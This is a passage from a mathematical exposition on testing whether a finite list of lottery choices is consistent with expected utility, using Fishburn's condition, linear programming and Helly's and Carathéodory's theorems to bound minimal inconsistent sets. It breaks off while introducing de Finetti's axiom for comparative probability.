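Lim and Strzalecki therefore propose a stronger axiom, strong independence, which leaves out the third lottery. It requires that if p₁ ≻ q₁ and p₂ − q₂ = λ(p₁ − q₁) for some positive λ, then p₂ ≻ q₂. A list violates this axiom whenever two of its difference vectors point in exactly opposite directions.

### Fishburn's condition

A list can be inconsistent even though no two of its comparisons conflict. Suppose a person makes these three choices:

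| Chosen | Refused | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 80% chance of $5 million | −0.20 | 1 | −0.80 |
| 35% chance of $5 million | 50% chance of $1 million | 0.15 | −0.50 | 0.35 |
| $5 million for certain | nothing for certain | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The last three columns give the difference vectors. Utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 fit the first and third rows, and 0, 0.5 and 1 fit the second and third. Utilities of 0, −0.75 and −1 fit the first and second, although they describe someone who prefers less money. But no utilities fit all three rows, because ten times the first row plus twenty times the second plus the third is zero in every column.

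We can also read these multipliers as numbers of tickets in an urn, with ten for the first row, twenty for the second and one for the third. If the person draws a ticket and gets the lottery she chose in that row, she has a 13/31 chance of nothing, a 10/31 chance of $1 million and an 8/31 chance of $5 million. Her chances are the same if she instead gets the lottery she refused.

Fishburn gave the general condition in *Separation theorems and expected utilities* (1975). As Lim and Strzalecki restate it, a list of strict comparisons is consistent with expected utility if and only if zero lies outside the convex hull of its difference vectors. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For the three choices above, the weighted average with weights 10/31, 20/31 and 1/31 is zero.

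The condition follows from a lemma that Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, dates to an 1873 paper by Gordan. For any finite list of vectors v₁, …, vₙ, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some u gives every vector a positive score, Σ u(z)·vᵢ(z) > 0.
- Zero is in the convex hull of the vectors.

If a weighted average of the vectors is zero, their scores cannot all be positive. The same weighted average of the scores would be zero, but an average of positive numbers is positive.

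To show that one of them must be true, suppose that zero is outside the hull, and let w be the point of the hull nearest to zero. Such a point exists because the hull is closed and bounded. We can use w itself as the utility function. Take any vector v in the list and move a fraction s of the way from w towards v. Writing w·v for the score that w gives v, the squared distance from zero is now

|w|² + 2s(w·v − |w|²) + s²|v − w|².

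If w·v were less than |w|², the middle term would be negative, and for small s it would outweigh the last term. The hull would then contain a point closer to zero than w, which is impossible. So w·v is at least |w|², which is positive. Every vector in the list therefore has a positive score, and applying this to difference vectors gives Fishburn's condition.

With three outcomes, we can draw the difference vectors as arrows from one point in a plane. The list is consistent when some straight line through that point has all the arrows strictly on one side. An arrow perpendicular to the line, on the same side, then gives a set of utilities. The Allais arrows point in opposite directions, so no such line exists. The three arrows from the table are also spread too widely to lie on one side of a line, but if we drop the 35% choice, the other two do. If we scale utilities so that $0 has utility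 0 and $5 million has utility 1, the nearest point of their convex hull to the starting point gives $1 million a utility of 1.8. She would then prefer $1 million to $5 million, which is odd, but the two remaining choices don't rule it out.

One can also draw the utilities. Each comparison then allows a half-plane of utility functions, and the list is consistent when all the half-planes overlap. A new comparison whose arrow lies between two existing ones adds no information, because every utility function that satisfies those two also satisfies the new one.

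For choices between certain outcomes, the condition reduces to the absence of a strict cycle. Border (2020), in *The uses of alternatives in economic theory*, proves this from Gordan's lemma. A choice of x over y gives a difference vector with 1 for x, −1 for y and 0 elsewhere. Suppose some weights make the vectors sum to zero, and start from a choice of x over y with a positive weight. Another choice with a positive weight, of y over some z, must cancel the −1 for y. The −1 for z must be cancelled in the same way, and so on. Because there are finitely many outcomes, the chain eventually repeats an outcome, which makes a cycle. With lotteries, the cancelling can be spread over several comparisons, which is why the Allais list is inconsistent without containing a cycle.

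### The linear program

Fishburn's condition turns the test into a linear program, that is, a search for the best value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Standard software solves these quickly. Linear programs do not allow strict inequalities, so we require each comparison to hold by a margin of at least t and make t as large as possible:

maximise t

subject to Σ u(z)·(pᵢ(z) − qᵢ(z)) ≥ t for every comparison i,

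and −1 ≤ u(z) ≤ 1 for every outcome z.

The limits on u stop t from growing without bound when we multiply all the utilities by a large number. Setting u and t to zero is always allowed, so the maximum value of t is never negative. If it is positive, the list is consistent and the solution gives utilities that fit it. If it is zero, no utilities fit.

For the first two rows of the table, the maximum is 1/15, with utilities of 1 for nothing, −8/15 for $1 million and −1 for $5 million. Adding the choice of $5 million over nothing reduces the maximum to zero.

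The alternative is to look for the weights directly. We need a number λᵢ ≥ 0 for every comparison such that

Σ λᵢ(pᵢ(z) − qᵢ(z)) = 0 for every outcome z, and Σ λᵢ = 1.

With n comparisons and m outcomes, this program has n variables and m + 1 equations. By Gordan's lemma, it has a solution exactly when the maximum of the first program is zero. In practice, solving the first program is enough, because solvers usually report a multiplier for each constraint along with the answer. The multipliers on the comparisons sum to one, and when the maximum is zero, they are weights that prove the inconsistency. For the three choices in the table, they are 10/31, 20/31 and 1/31.

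Either answer is easy to check by hand. For utilities, one calculates the expected utility of each chosen and refused lottery, and for weights, one adds up the weighted difference vectors. Checking helps when the software reports a maximum like 10⁻¹², which could be a real margin or a rounding error. If all the probabilities are rational numbers and the list is inconsistent, a theorem in Border's notes guarantees that some set of whole-number weights makes the vectors sum to exactly zero.

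The weights also show which comparisons produce the contradiction. Those with positive weight are inconsistent even without the zero-weight ones, although some smaller subset of them may be inconsistent too.

The utilities are only one of many sets that fit, and the size of t doesn't measure how strongly the person holds her preferences. To see what the list implies about $1 million, we can set u($0) = 0 and u($5 million) = 1, provided she prefers $5 million to nothing, and then find the smallest and largest values of u($1 million) that satisfy the constraints. Her choice of $1 million over an 80% chance of $5 million implies only that u($1 million) is above 0.8.

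### Strong independence for longer lists

Lim and Strzalecki also express Fishburn's condition as an axiom. Their k-strong independence requires that if pᵢ ≻ qᵢ for i = 1, …, k − 1 and

pₖ − qₖ = λ₁(p₁ − q₁) + … + λₖ₋₁(pₖ₋₁ − qₖ₋₁), with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

then pₖ ≻ qₖ. For k = 2 this is strong independence. They prove that a list of n comparisons is consistent with expected utility if and only if it satisfies n-strong independence, though the number of outcomes limits the k that one needs to check.

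The axiom singles out one comparison and asks whether the others imply its reverse. In the table, reversing the 35% choice gives the vector (−0.15, 0.50, −0.35). This is ½ times the first row plus 1/20 times the third:

½(−0.20, 1, −0.80) + 1/20(−1, 0, 1) = (−0.15, 0.50, −0.35).

She chose a 35% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million, but 3-strong independence requires anyone who made her other two choices to have the opposite preference.

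The general proof uses the same rearrangement. If some weights make the difference vectors sum to zero, we can move a comparison with a positive weight to the other side and divide by that weight. This writes the reverse of that comparison as a non-negative combination of the others, so the list violates the axiom. Conversely, if the reverse of one comparison is such a combination, moving it back gives weights that put zero in the convex hull.

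As written, the axiom must hold however we number the comparisons and whichever lottery in each pair we call p. n comparisons can be numbered and labeled in 2ⁿ·n! ways, which is 48 for three comparisons and about 3.7 billion for ten. The linear program for ten comparisons over three outcomes has four variables, the three utilities and t. Lim and Strzalecki point out that the work required by Karmarkar's 1984 algorithm grows at most in proportion to m^(3/2)·n²·L, where L is the number of bits in each number.

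The test is somewhat easier than the figure of 3.7 billion implies, because the order of the comparisons on the right-hand side doesn't matter and the recorded choices determine which lottery in each pair is p. It is enough to check, for each comparison, whether its reverse is a combination of the others. This takes n linear programs, while testing expected utility directly still takes only one.

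Lim and Strzalecki value the axiom because readers can compare it with ordinary independence and see what is missing. It is also easier to judge whether a reasonable person should obey the axiom than whether zero should lie outside a convex hull. They do not recommend using the axiom as a test.

### Increasing and concave utility

The first two choices in the table fit expected utility only if the person prefers less money. Most economists would call them inconsistent, and they fail the test if we also require utility to increase with money. To add this requirement, we take each pair of neighbouring sums of money, add a comparison in which she prefers the larger for certain to the smaller for certain, and apply Fishburn's condition to the longer list. Neighbouring sums are enough because the comparisons between other sums follow from them.

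The table includes the preference for $5 million over nothing as an explicit choice. If the test instead assumes that more money is better, the first two rows are inconsistent by themselves. Someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an 80% chance of $5 million must, by independence, keep that preference when both lotteries are mixed equally with nothing. She therefore prefers a 50% chance of $1 million to a 40% chance of $5 million. Since a 40% chance of $5 million is better than a 35% chance, she should also prefer the 50% chance of $1 million to the 35% chance of $5 million, which contradicts the second row.

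This argument uses independence once and first-order stochastic dominance once, and it passes through the 40% lottery, which she never saw. Neither axiom detects the problem on its own. Lim and Strzalecki combine them in an axiom they call cancellation. It requires that if p₁ ≻ q₁, and for some α between 0 and 1 the mixture

αq₁ + (1−α)p₂ equals or dominates αp₁ + (1−α)q₂,

then p₂ ≻ q₂. The mixture on the left contains the lottery she refused, q₁, in place of the one she chose, p₁. If it is at least as good anyway, then p₂ must be better than q₂ by enough to make up for this. In the example, take p₁ and q₁ from the first row, let p₂ be the 50% chance of $1 million and q₂ the 35% chance of $5 million, and set α = ⅓. Both mixtures give $1 million with probability ⅓. The one on the left gives $5 million with probability 0.267, against 0.233 on the right, so it dominates. A version of the axiom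 for n comparisons is necessary and sufficient for expected utility with an increasing utility function.

Lim and Strzalecki's simulations suggest that most violations are combined in this way. They took 749,700 pairs of comparisons between lotteries with two possible prizes and calculated what a person would choose under one form of prospect theory. With one set of parameters based on earlier research, 834 pairs of choices were inconsistent with increasing utility. None of them violated only strong independence or only dominance.

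Concavity is a further restriction. It means that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, so the person never prefers a gamble to its expected value in money. For each sum between two neighbours, we require it to have at least as much utility as the gamble between those neighbours with the same expected value. Here this gives

u($1 million) ≥ 0.8·u($0) + 0.2·u($5 million).

A single choice can be inconsistent with increasing and concave utility. Suppose someone chooses a 10% chance of $5 million over a 60% chance of $1 million. If u($0) = 0 and u($5 million) = 1, this choice implies that u($1 million) is below ⅙, but concavity requires it to be at least ⅕. The cancellation axiom for increasing and concave utility has the same form as before, except that one mixture now dominates another if every utility function of this kind gives it at least as high an expected utility.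 Data on lotteries are more informative about concavity than data on purchases. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* notes that Afriat's work on consumer demand implies that purchases cannot test whether utility is concave.

### Recorded indifferences

Some experiments let people report indifference between two lotteries p and q. Each such answer adds the equation Σ u(z)·(p(z) − q(z)) = 0 to the program, with no margin t. An answer that p is at least as good as q adds the inequality Σ u(z)·(p(z) − q(z)) ≥ 0, also with no margin. The concavity constraints have this form too.

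Gordan's lemma covers only strict comparisons, but Border gives an extension from Motzkin's 1934 dissertation that also covers weak preferences and indifferences. Either some utility function satisfies all the constraints, or some weighted sum of the vectors is zero. In that sum, the weights on strict and weak preferences cannot be negative, and at least one strict preference must have a positive weight. The weight on an indifference can have either sign, because we can read the indifference in either direction.

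For example, suppose a person is indifferent between $1 million for certain and an 80% chance of $5 million, but strictly prefers a 50% chance of $1 million to a 40% chance of $5 million. The vectors are (−0.20, 1, −0.80) for the indifference and (−0.10, 0.50, −0.40) for the strict preference. A weight of 1 on the strict preference and −½ on the indifference makes the weighted sum zero, so no utilities fit both.

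Most experiments force people to choose, and Lim and Strzalecki read every forced choice as a strict preference, which can make a consistent person look inconsistent. If her utilities are 0 for nothing, 10/11 for $1 million and 1 for $5 million, she is indifferent within both of Allais's pairs. If she tosses a coin for each choice, half the time no utility function will represent both of her choices as strict preferences. Reading the choices as weak preferences would avoid this, but then every list of choices would pass the test.

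### Why violations of continuity leave no trace

Suppose a person ranks lotteries lexicographically by a list of expected utilities. If her preferences violate continuity, they have no expected-utility representation, but any finite list of her strict preferences still passes Fishburn's test.

To prove this, let u₁, u₂, …, uₖ be the utility functions on her list, in order of priority. When she strictly prefers p to q, the first function that distinguishes them gives p − q a positive score. In any weighted average of the difference vectors from her choices, let uᵢ be the first function that gives a nonzero score to any vector with nonzero weight. All earlier functions give these vectors a score of zero, so uᵢ gives none of them a negative score and at least one a positive score. The average therefore has a positive score under uᵢ and cannot be zero. This means zero is outside the convex hull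 of the difference vectors, so some single utility function fits all her choices.

A low enough utility for death will always fit a finite list of choices made by the rule that puts the chance of death first. An experimenter could find a choice that any given set of utilities doesn't fit by asking about a smaller difference in risk, but an even lower utility for death would fit both the new answer and the earlier ones.

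The result also applies to people who do not consciously follow such a rule. Blume and colleagues state a theorem that every complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence has a lexicographic list of this kind. Any finite list of strict choices that is consistent with these three axioms is therefore still consistent when continuity is added. Mononen (2025) shows in *The Empirical Content of Expected Utility* that completeness, transitivity and strong independence contain all of the theory's empirical content, but that continuity does have empirical content when combined with some commonly used weaker forms of independence.

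An example with recorded indifferences shows how that can happen. Suppose someone always prefers the lottery with the lower chance of death. If the chances are equal and positive, she prefers the one with the higher chance of the prize, but if neither lottery can kill her, she is indifferent. Her ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies Jensen's independence axiom, which covers only strict preferences. She reports that she is indifferent between the prize and nothing happening, but strictly prefers a coin toss between death and the prize to a coin toss between death and nothing. No utility function fits both answers. Jensen's continuity axiom would exclude this ranking, because together with his independence axiom it implies that mixing preserves indifference. Strong independence for recorded indifferences excludes it even without continuity.

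Finite data can still support continuity. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2020) report in *Non-human primates satisfy utility maximization* that monkeys complied with the axiom. Given that p ≻ q ≻ r, Jensen's axiom requires one mixture of p and r that is better than q and one that is worse, and two further choices can show that both exist. But if q beats every mixture that an experimenter tries, a mixture with a smaller share of r might still beat q. If a person's ranking of lotteries over three outcomes is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, then by Bauch's theorem one truthful report of indifference between two different lotteries establishes continuity for the whole ranking.

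An experimenter who wants to predict choices outside the list must assume some form of continuity. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* makes this assumption from the start, on the grounds that without it no finite amount of data would allow meaningful inferences. If preferences could change abruptly anywhere, a choice between two lotteries would not help predict the choice between two very similar ones.

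## Bounding the size of the smallest inconsistency

A strict cycle can be much longer than the contradiction inside it. Suppose someone compares six lotteries whose possible prizes are a holiday, a bicycle and a camera. The table gives the chance of each prize in sixths.

| Lottery | holiday | bicycle | camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| L2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| L3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| L4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
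| L5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| L6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

She prefers each lottery to the next one down, and she prefers L6 to L1. If we drop any one of these six preferences, some ordinal utility function fits the other five. But just two of them are enough to rule out expected utility. L1 has a 1/6 chance of the holiday where L2 has a 1/6 chance of the bicycle, and L4 and L5 differ in the reverse way. Preferring L1 to L2 therefore requires the holiday to have a higher utility than the bicycle, while preferring L4 to L5 requires the opposite.

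With m outcomes, a minimal inconsistent set has at most m comparisons. Lim and Strzalecki prove this in terms of their axiom, m-strong independence, by showing that a list of more than m comparisons is consistent with expected utility if it satisfies the axiom. So if someone makes a thousand choices between lotteries over three prizes and no utilities fit them all, then some two or three of those choices conflict.

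### Why the dimension is m − 1

The bound has two short proofs, one about utilities and one about difference vectors. Both proofs depend on the dimension of the space the utilities and vectors lie in.

The utilities of m outcomes form a point in m-dimensional space. Adding the same constant to every utility does not affect any comparison, so we can choose the constant to make the utilities sum to zero, as Lim and Strzalecki do. This leaves m − 1 dimensions, the same number as for the difference vectors.

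Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number doesn't affect any comparison either, but fixing the unit to remove another dimension can break the proof. Lim and Strzalecki mention requiring the squares of the utilities to sum to one. This puts the utilities on the surface of a sphere, where the straight segment between two points leaves the surface. The sets of utilities that fit each comparison are then no longer convex, and the proof needs them to be.

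### Helly's theorem

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Eduard Helly discovered his theorem about such sets in 1913. It applies to any finite family of more than d convex sets in d-dimensional space. If every d + 1 of the sets share a point, then all of them share a point.

In a plane, this means it is enough to check the sets three at a time. Checking pairs is not enough. If we extend the sides of a triangle into lines, any two of the lines meet, but no point is on all three.

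Each comparison allows a half-space of utilities, which is convex. Suppose a minimal inconsistent set had more than m comparisons. Any m of them would be consistent, so any m of the half-spaces would share a point. Since the space has m − 1 dimensions, Helly's theorem would imply that all the half-spaces share a point. The utilities at that point would fit every comparison, which contradicts the set being inconsistent.

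Johann Radon published a proof of Helly's theorem in 1921, two years before Helly published his own. The proof is easiest to follow for four convex sets A, B, C and D in a plane, any three of which share a point. Let a be a point in B, C and D, let b be a point in A, C and D, let c be a point in A, B and D, and let d be a point in A, B and C. There are two cases.

- One of the points, say a, is in the triangle formed by the other three. Since b, c and d are all in A, and A is convex, a is in A too. It is therefore in all four sets.
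- Two segments cross, say the one from a to b and the one from c to d. Both a and b are in C and D, so the crossing point is also in C and D. Both c and d are in A and B, so the crossing point is in A and B as well.

Radon showed that we can split any d + 2 points in d dimensions into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and a point in the overlap is in all d + 2 sets. For a larger family, we replace two of the sets with their intersection. By the case just proved, every d + 1 sets in the new family still share a point, so we can repeat this until only d + 2 sets remain.

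### Carathéodory's theorem

The other proof starts from the weights that show a list is inconsistent. By Carathéodory's theorem (1911), any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of that set.

Fishburn's condition implies that the convex hull of an inconsistent list's difference vectors contains zero. These vectors lie in a space of m − 1 dimensions, so zero is a weighted average of at most m of them. The corresponding comparisons are inconsistent by themselves. A minimal inconsistent set contains no smaller inconsistent set, so it has at most m members.

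The proof of Carathéodory's theorem also gives a method for shrinking a contradiction. Suppose n difference vectors v₁, …, vₙ, with n greater than m, have a weighted average of zero under positive weights λ₁, …, λₙ that sum to one.

1. Find numbers c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero, such that Σ cᵢvᵢ = 0 and Σ cᵢ = 0. The first condition amounts to m − 1 equations and the second to one more. With m equations and more than m unknowns, there is always such a solution.
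2. Replace each weight λᵢ with λᵢ − t·cᵢ. For every t, the new weights still sum to one and the weighted average is still zero.
3. Increase t from zero until some weight first reaches zero, which must happen because at least one cᵢ is positive. Drop the comparisons with zero weight.
4. Repeat while more than m comparisons remain.

The six preferences in the table show how this works. Their difference vectors sum to zero, so we can start with a weight of 1/6 on each. The preferences for L1 over L2 and L4 over L5 cancel, as do those for L2 over L3 and L5 over L6. We can therefore take c to be 1 for the first pair, −1 for the second pair and 0 for the other two preferences. At t = 1/6, the weights are

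(0, 1/3, 1/6, 0, 1/3, 1/6).

Four comparisons remain, still more than three. Moving the weight from L2 over L3 and L5 over L6 to the other two leaves ½ on L3 over L4 and ½ on L6 over L1. These two preferences conflict on whether to exchange a 1/6 chance of the camera for a 1/6 chance of the bicycle.

The two proofs lead to the same contradictions. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) states this connection for a related problem, in which a minimal infeasible set of inequalities corresponds to a minimal simplex that contains a given point. A simplex is a segment, a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions. For comparisons between lotteries, the point is zero and the corners are the difference vectors.

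### The exact size of a contradiction

We can say exactly which sets of comparisons are minimal. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, give a criterion that they credit to Motzkin and Fan. Applied to lotteries, it says that k comparisons form a minimal inconsistent set if and only if

- some strictly positive weights make their difference vectors sum to zero, and
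- those vectors span exactly k − 1 dimensions.

The original criterion is for inequalities that allow equality. It also applies to strict inequalities because, for a finite list, we can scale up the utilities until every positive score is at least 1.

If the vectors span k − 1 dimensions, the weights are unique apart from a common factor. All of them are positive, so if we drop any comparison, no weights make the remaining vectors sum to zero, and the remaining comparisons are therefore consistent. If the vectors spanned fewer dimensions, a second set of numbers, not proportional to the weights, would also make them sum to zero. We could then subtract a multiple of those numbers from the weights, as in Carathéodory's proof, and get a contradiction with fewer comparisons.

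So if all the difference vectors in a list span r dimensions, every minimal inconsistent set in it has at most r + 1 members. Since r is at most m − 1, this bound is never larger than m, and it can be much smaller. Suppose a questionnaire uses ten prizes, but the two lotteries in each question differ only in their chances of the holiday, the bicycle and the camera. The difference vectors then span at most two dimensions, so every minimal inconsistent set has at most three answers. If all the difference vectors point in the same direction or its opposite, every minimal inconsistent set has exactly two answers.

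### A contradiction that uses every outcome

The bound of m cannot be lowered in general, because the following example, worked out for this report, reaches it for every m. Someone prefers getting each of m prizes for certain to a lottery that gives each prize with probability 1/m. She might have these preferences if the prizes were almost equally good and she disliked waiting for the draw.

Her m preferences are inconsistent with expected utility, because the expected utility of the even lottery is the average of the m prizes' utilities, and those utilities can't all be above their average. But any m − 1 of the preferences are consistent. For example, if we leave out the preference for the camera, we can give the camera a utility of 0 and every other prize a utility of 1. The even lottery then has an expected utility of (m − 1)/m, which is less than 1.

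With three prizes, the difference vectors are

(⅔, −⅓, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, −⅓, ⅔).

They form a triangle around zero and span two dimensions, as the criterion requires for three comparisons. Each recorded preference is for a sure prize over the same lottery, so the preferences contain no cycle and an ordinal utility function fits them.

Amaldi and colleagues describe minimal contradictions geometrically by reversing all the inequalities. Here this means looking for utilities that give each difference vector a score of at most 1, instead of at least 1. The utilities that meet this condition and sum to zero form a triangle with corners at (1, 1, −2), (1, −2, 1) and (−2, 1, 1). The utilities at each corner fit two of her preferences and violate the third.

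A strict cycle through m prizes, each received for certain, also reaches the bound. May's cycle among three marriage partners is an example with m = 3. Minimal contradictions of every smaller size down to two also exist, because we can use an even lottery over only some of the prizes.

### Finding a minimal set in a long list

We can find one minimal inconsistent set by going through the comparisons one at a time and deleting each one whose removal leaves the list inconsistent. The final list is minimal because each comparison we kept was necessary for the inconsistency when we checked it, and it remains necessary after later deletions. This takes one linear program per comparison.

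*Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) uses this method for a different problem. Given a convex set of lotteries for each stakeholder, it looks for a lottery that belongs to all but a few of the sets. The space of lotteries over m outcomes has m − 1 dimensions, so Helly's theorem again implies that if no lottery belongs to every set, then some m or fewer of the sets have no lottery in common.

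A linear program can also find a minimal inconsistent set directly. The weights that prove a list of comparisons inconsistent form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. According to a theorem of Gleeson and Ryan that Amaldi and colleagues cite, each corner of the polyhedron corresponds to one minimal inconsistent set, which consists of the comparisons with positive weight at that corner. So if the solver returns a corner, no more comparisons need to be deleted.

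The six preferences over the holiday, bicycle and camera contain five minimal inconsistent sets. Three are pairs of opposite preferences. The other two each contain three preferences, every second one around the cycle. Equal weights of 1/6 lie inside the polyhedron, not at a corner, so they don't identify any of the five sets.

Finding the smallest contradiction is harder than finding a minimal one. Amaldi and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm for general linear inequalities can always find an infeasible set within a fixed multiple of the smallest size. When there are few outcomes, we can check every set of comparisons no larger than the number of outcomes. Twenty comparisons over three outcomes contain only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. But 100 comparisons over ten outcomes contain about 17 trillion sets of ten, which is too many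 to check.

The bound also helps to find the fewest comparisons we must remove to make a list consistent. The method in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* adapts easily to this problem. We find a contradiction of at most m comparisons, at least one of which must be removed. We then try removing each in turn and repeat the test on what remains. To check whether r removals are enough, we follow at most mʳ branches to the end, or 81 for three outcomes and four removals.

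### Turning a contradiction into a cycle

Many inconsistent lists contain no cycle, but independence lets us derive one from any of them. To do so, we reverse the replacement argument that Hara and colleagues use to find a common utility for acyclic preferences. We take a minimal inconsistent set of k comparisons, with the weights that make its difference vectors sum to zero, and start with the weighted mixture of the rejected lotteries. We then replace each rejected lottery with the one chosen over it, and each replacement makes the mixture strictly better. The last mixture equals the first, so the steps form a strict cycle of length k, which is at most m.

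The weights are all ⅓ for the person who prefers each of three prizes to the even lottery. We start with a mixture of three copies of the even lottery and replace one copy at a time.

| Step | holiday | bicycle | camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Replace one copy with the holiday | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Replace another with the bicycle | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Replace the last with the camera | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

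Each row is better than the one above it, yet the last row is the same as the first.

The method works in the same way with unequal weights. For the earlier three choices over $0, $1 million and $5 million, the weights were 10/31, 20/31 and 1/31. In thirty-firsts, the cycle is:

| Step | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the rejected lotteries | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Replace the 80% chance of $5 million with $1 million | 11 | 20 | 0 |
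| Replace the 50% chance of $1 million with the 35% chance of $5 million | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Replace nothing with $5 million | 13 | 10 | 8 |

The third lottery in each step of this construction is a mixture of lotteries from the list, so its probabilities are never negative. Applying independence directly to two recorded pairs can require a lottery with negative probabilities, which is impossible.

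Independence alone can't produce a shorter cycle from the same k comparisons. We derive this here as follows. Any preference that follows from a recorded one by independence has a difference vector pointing in the same direction as the recorded one's. The difference vectors around a cycle sum to zero, so a derived cycle gives weights that make the recorded vectors sum to zero. In a minimal inconsistent set, all such weights must be positive, so the cycle must use every comparison. A shorter cycle is possible if we also apply transitivity, because it turns any strict cycle into a lottery that is strictly better than itself.

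### Cycles in complete rankings

If a complete ranking has a strict cycle, it also has a cycle of three links, in which at least two are strict and the third may be an indifference. This holds for any number of outcomes and doesn't require the independence axiom.

To see why, take a strict cycle p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ p₃ ≻ … ≻ pₖ ≻ p₁ with more than three links. If the person finds p₃ at least as good as p₁, then p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ p₃ ≿ p₁ is a cycle of the required kind. Otherwise, because her ranking is complete, she strictly prefers p₁ to p₃, and leaving out p₂ gives a strict cycle with one link fewer. Repeating this must eventually produce a three-link cycle, since she can't strictly prefer each of two lotteries to the other.

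This argument doesn't work for a recorded list, because the person may never have compared p₁ with p₃. In the example with six lotteries, nobody asked her about L1 and L3. If she says she prefers L3, there is a cycle of three. If she says L1, the cycle shrinks from six to five. At most three questions of this kind, including this one, produce a cycle of three.

The shortest cycle must sometimes include an indifference. Suppose someone has the strict cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a and is indifferent between a and c and between b and d. No three of these options form a strict cycle, but a ≻ b ≻ c ~ a still violates transitivity.

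Even when a ranking is complete and satisfies independence, its shortest strict cycle can have m links. One example is a person who prefers each of m prizes to the even lottery over them, where m is at least three. She also has every strict preference that follows from these by independence, and she is indifferent between any other two lotteries. Her ranking is complete and satisfies independence. The difference vector of each strict preference points in one of m directions. Vectors in fewer than m of these directions can't sum to zero, as the difference vectors around a cycle must, so every strict cycle has at least m links. With ten prizes, she has no strict cycle with fewer than ten links, although she has many three-link cycles that include an indifference.

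But a three-link cycle with indifferences doesn't imply that there is a strict cycle. For example, the person whose only coalition gives $100 utilities of 0.5 and 0.75 is indifferent between $100 and either a 60% or a 61% chance of $500, but she prefers the 61% chance to the 60% chance. Her strict preferences are still transitive, so they never form a cycle.

### When the bound is lower

Assumptions about a person's tastes can reduce the number of choices needed to form a contradiction. We derive the results in this part from Helly's theorem.

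If utility increases with money, we can set the utility of the smallest prize to 0 and that of the largest to 1. This keeps the sets convex, unlike putting the utilities on a sphere, because it only fixes two coordinates. The other m − 2 utilities remain free, so Helly's theorem applies in m − 2 dimensions, and the smallest contradiction involves at most m − 1 recorded choices. Assuming that utility is also concave does not raise the bound, since a mixture of two concave utility functions is concave.

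So with three sums of money, two choices are always enough to show an inconsistency. For example, the first two choices over $0, $1 million and $5 million conflict once we assume that more money is better, because one requires the utility of $1 million to be above 0.8 and the other requires it to be below 0.7.

Recorded indifferences also lower the bound. Each indifference gives an equation that the utilities must satisfy, and each independent equation removes one dimension. If there are j independent equations, a contradiction needs at most m − j strict preferences in addition to the indifferences. For instance, with four outcomes and one recorded indifference between different lotteries, a contradiction needs at most three strict preferences.

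### When there is no bound

If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, minimal inconsistent sets can be arbitrarily large. For any number m, we can choose m of the outcomes and suppose the person prefers each of them to an even lottery over all m. These m comparisons form a minimal inconsistent set.

Each lottery has finitely many prizes, so any finite list of comparisons still involves only finitely many outcomes, and the theorem applies with m equal to the number of different prizes in the list. But if every comparison introduces new prizes, m grows with the list. Lim and Strzalecki consider the case in which all the prizes in all the lotteries are different. Each difference vector then has nonzero entries where the others have zeros, so no weights can make the vectors cancel, whatever the person chooses. A contradiction is possible only if the same prizes appear in more than one comparison.

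The theorem also requires the list of comparisons to be finite. Take the person who first minimises her chance of death. She prefers a prize to nothing happening, but for every whole number n above 1, she prefers nothing happening to a gamble with a 1/n chance of death and otherwise the prize. Suppose the list contains all these preferences. If nothing happening has utility 0 and the prize has utility 1, the preference for a given n requires the utility of death to be below −(n − 1), so no utility of death satisfies them all.

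Any finite part of this list is consistent, because a low enough utility for death satisfies it. The whole list is inconsistent, because no real number is below −(n − 1) for every n. So even with only three outcomes, an infinite list can be inconsistent without having a finite inconsistent part. This list has no minimal inconsistent part either. Any inconsistent part must include infinitely many values of n, and after we remove one, the rest still require the utility of death to be below every real number.

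## Cycle bounds for subjective probability and for consumer demand

In the choices so far, the experimenter stated the probabilities and only the utilities were unknown. A bettor at a racecourse has no stated probabilities, but she may still think one horse is more likely to win than another. When her judgements contradict each other, the number of horses limits the size of the smallest contradiction in almost the same way as before. There is no such limit for a consumer who buys three or more goods, because her shortest cycle can be arbitrarily long.

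### Which event is likelier

Suppose a bettor can't put odds on the five horses in a race, but for any two groups of horses she can say which is likelier to include the winner. Each possible winner is a state, and each group is an event. Her ranking of all 32 events is transitive and has no ties. A probability fits the ranking if she ranks one event above another exactly when the first event's states have the higher total probability.

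In 1931, Bruno de Finetti proposed an axiom for such rankings that resembles independence. Adding the same horse to two groups that don't contain it must not change their order. So if horse 1 is more likely to win than horse 2, then "1 or 3" is more likely than "2 or 3". De Finetti asked whether every ranking that satisfies this axiom and gives each horse some chance of winning can be produced by assigning probabilities to the horses.

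We again write each judgement as a difference vector, with a 1 for each horse that is only in the likelier group, a −1 for each horse that is only in the other group, and a 0 for the rest. A probability fits the judgement if it gives this vector a positive score. The test is the same as for lotteries, except that the unknown numbers are now probabilities.

A cancellation condition rules out lists of judgements in which every horse appears equally often on both sides. For example, the bettor might say that

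- 1 is likelier than 2,
- "2 or 3" is likelier than 4, and
- 4 is likelier than "1 or 3".

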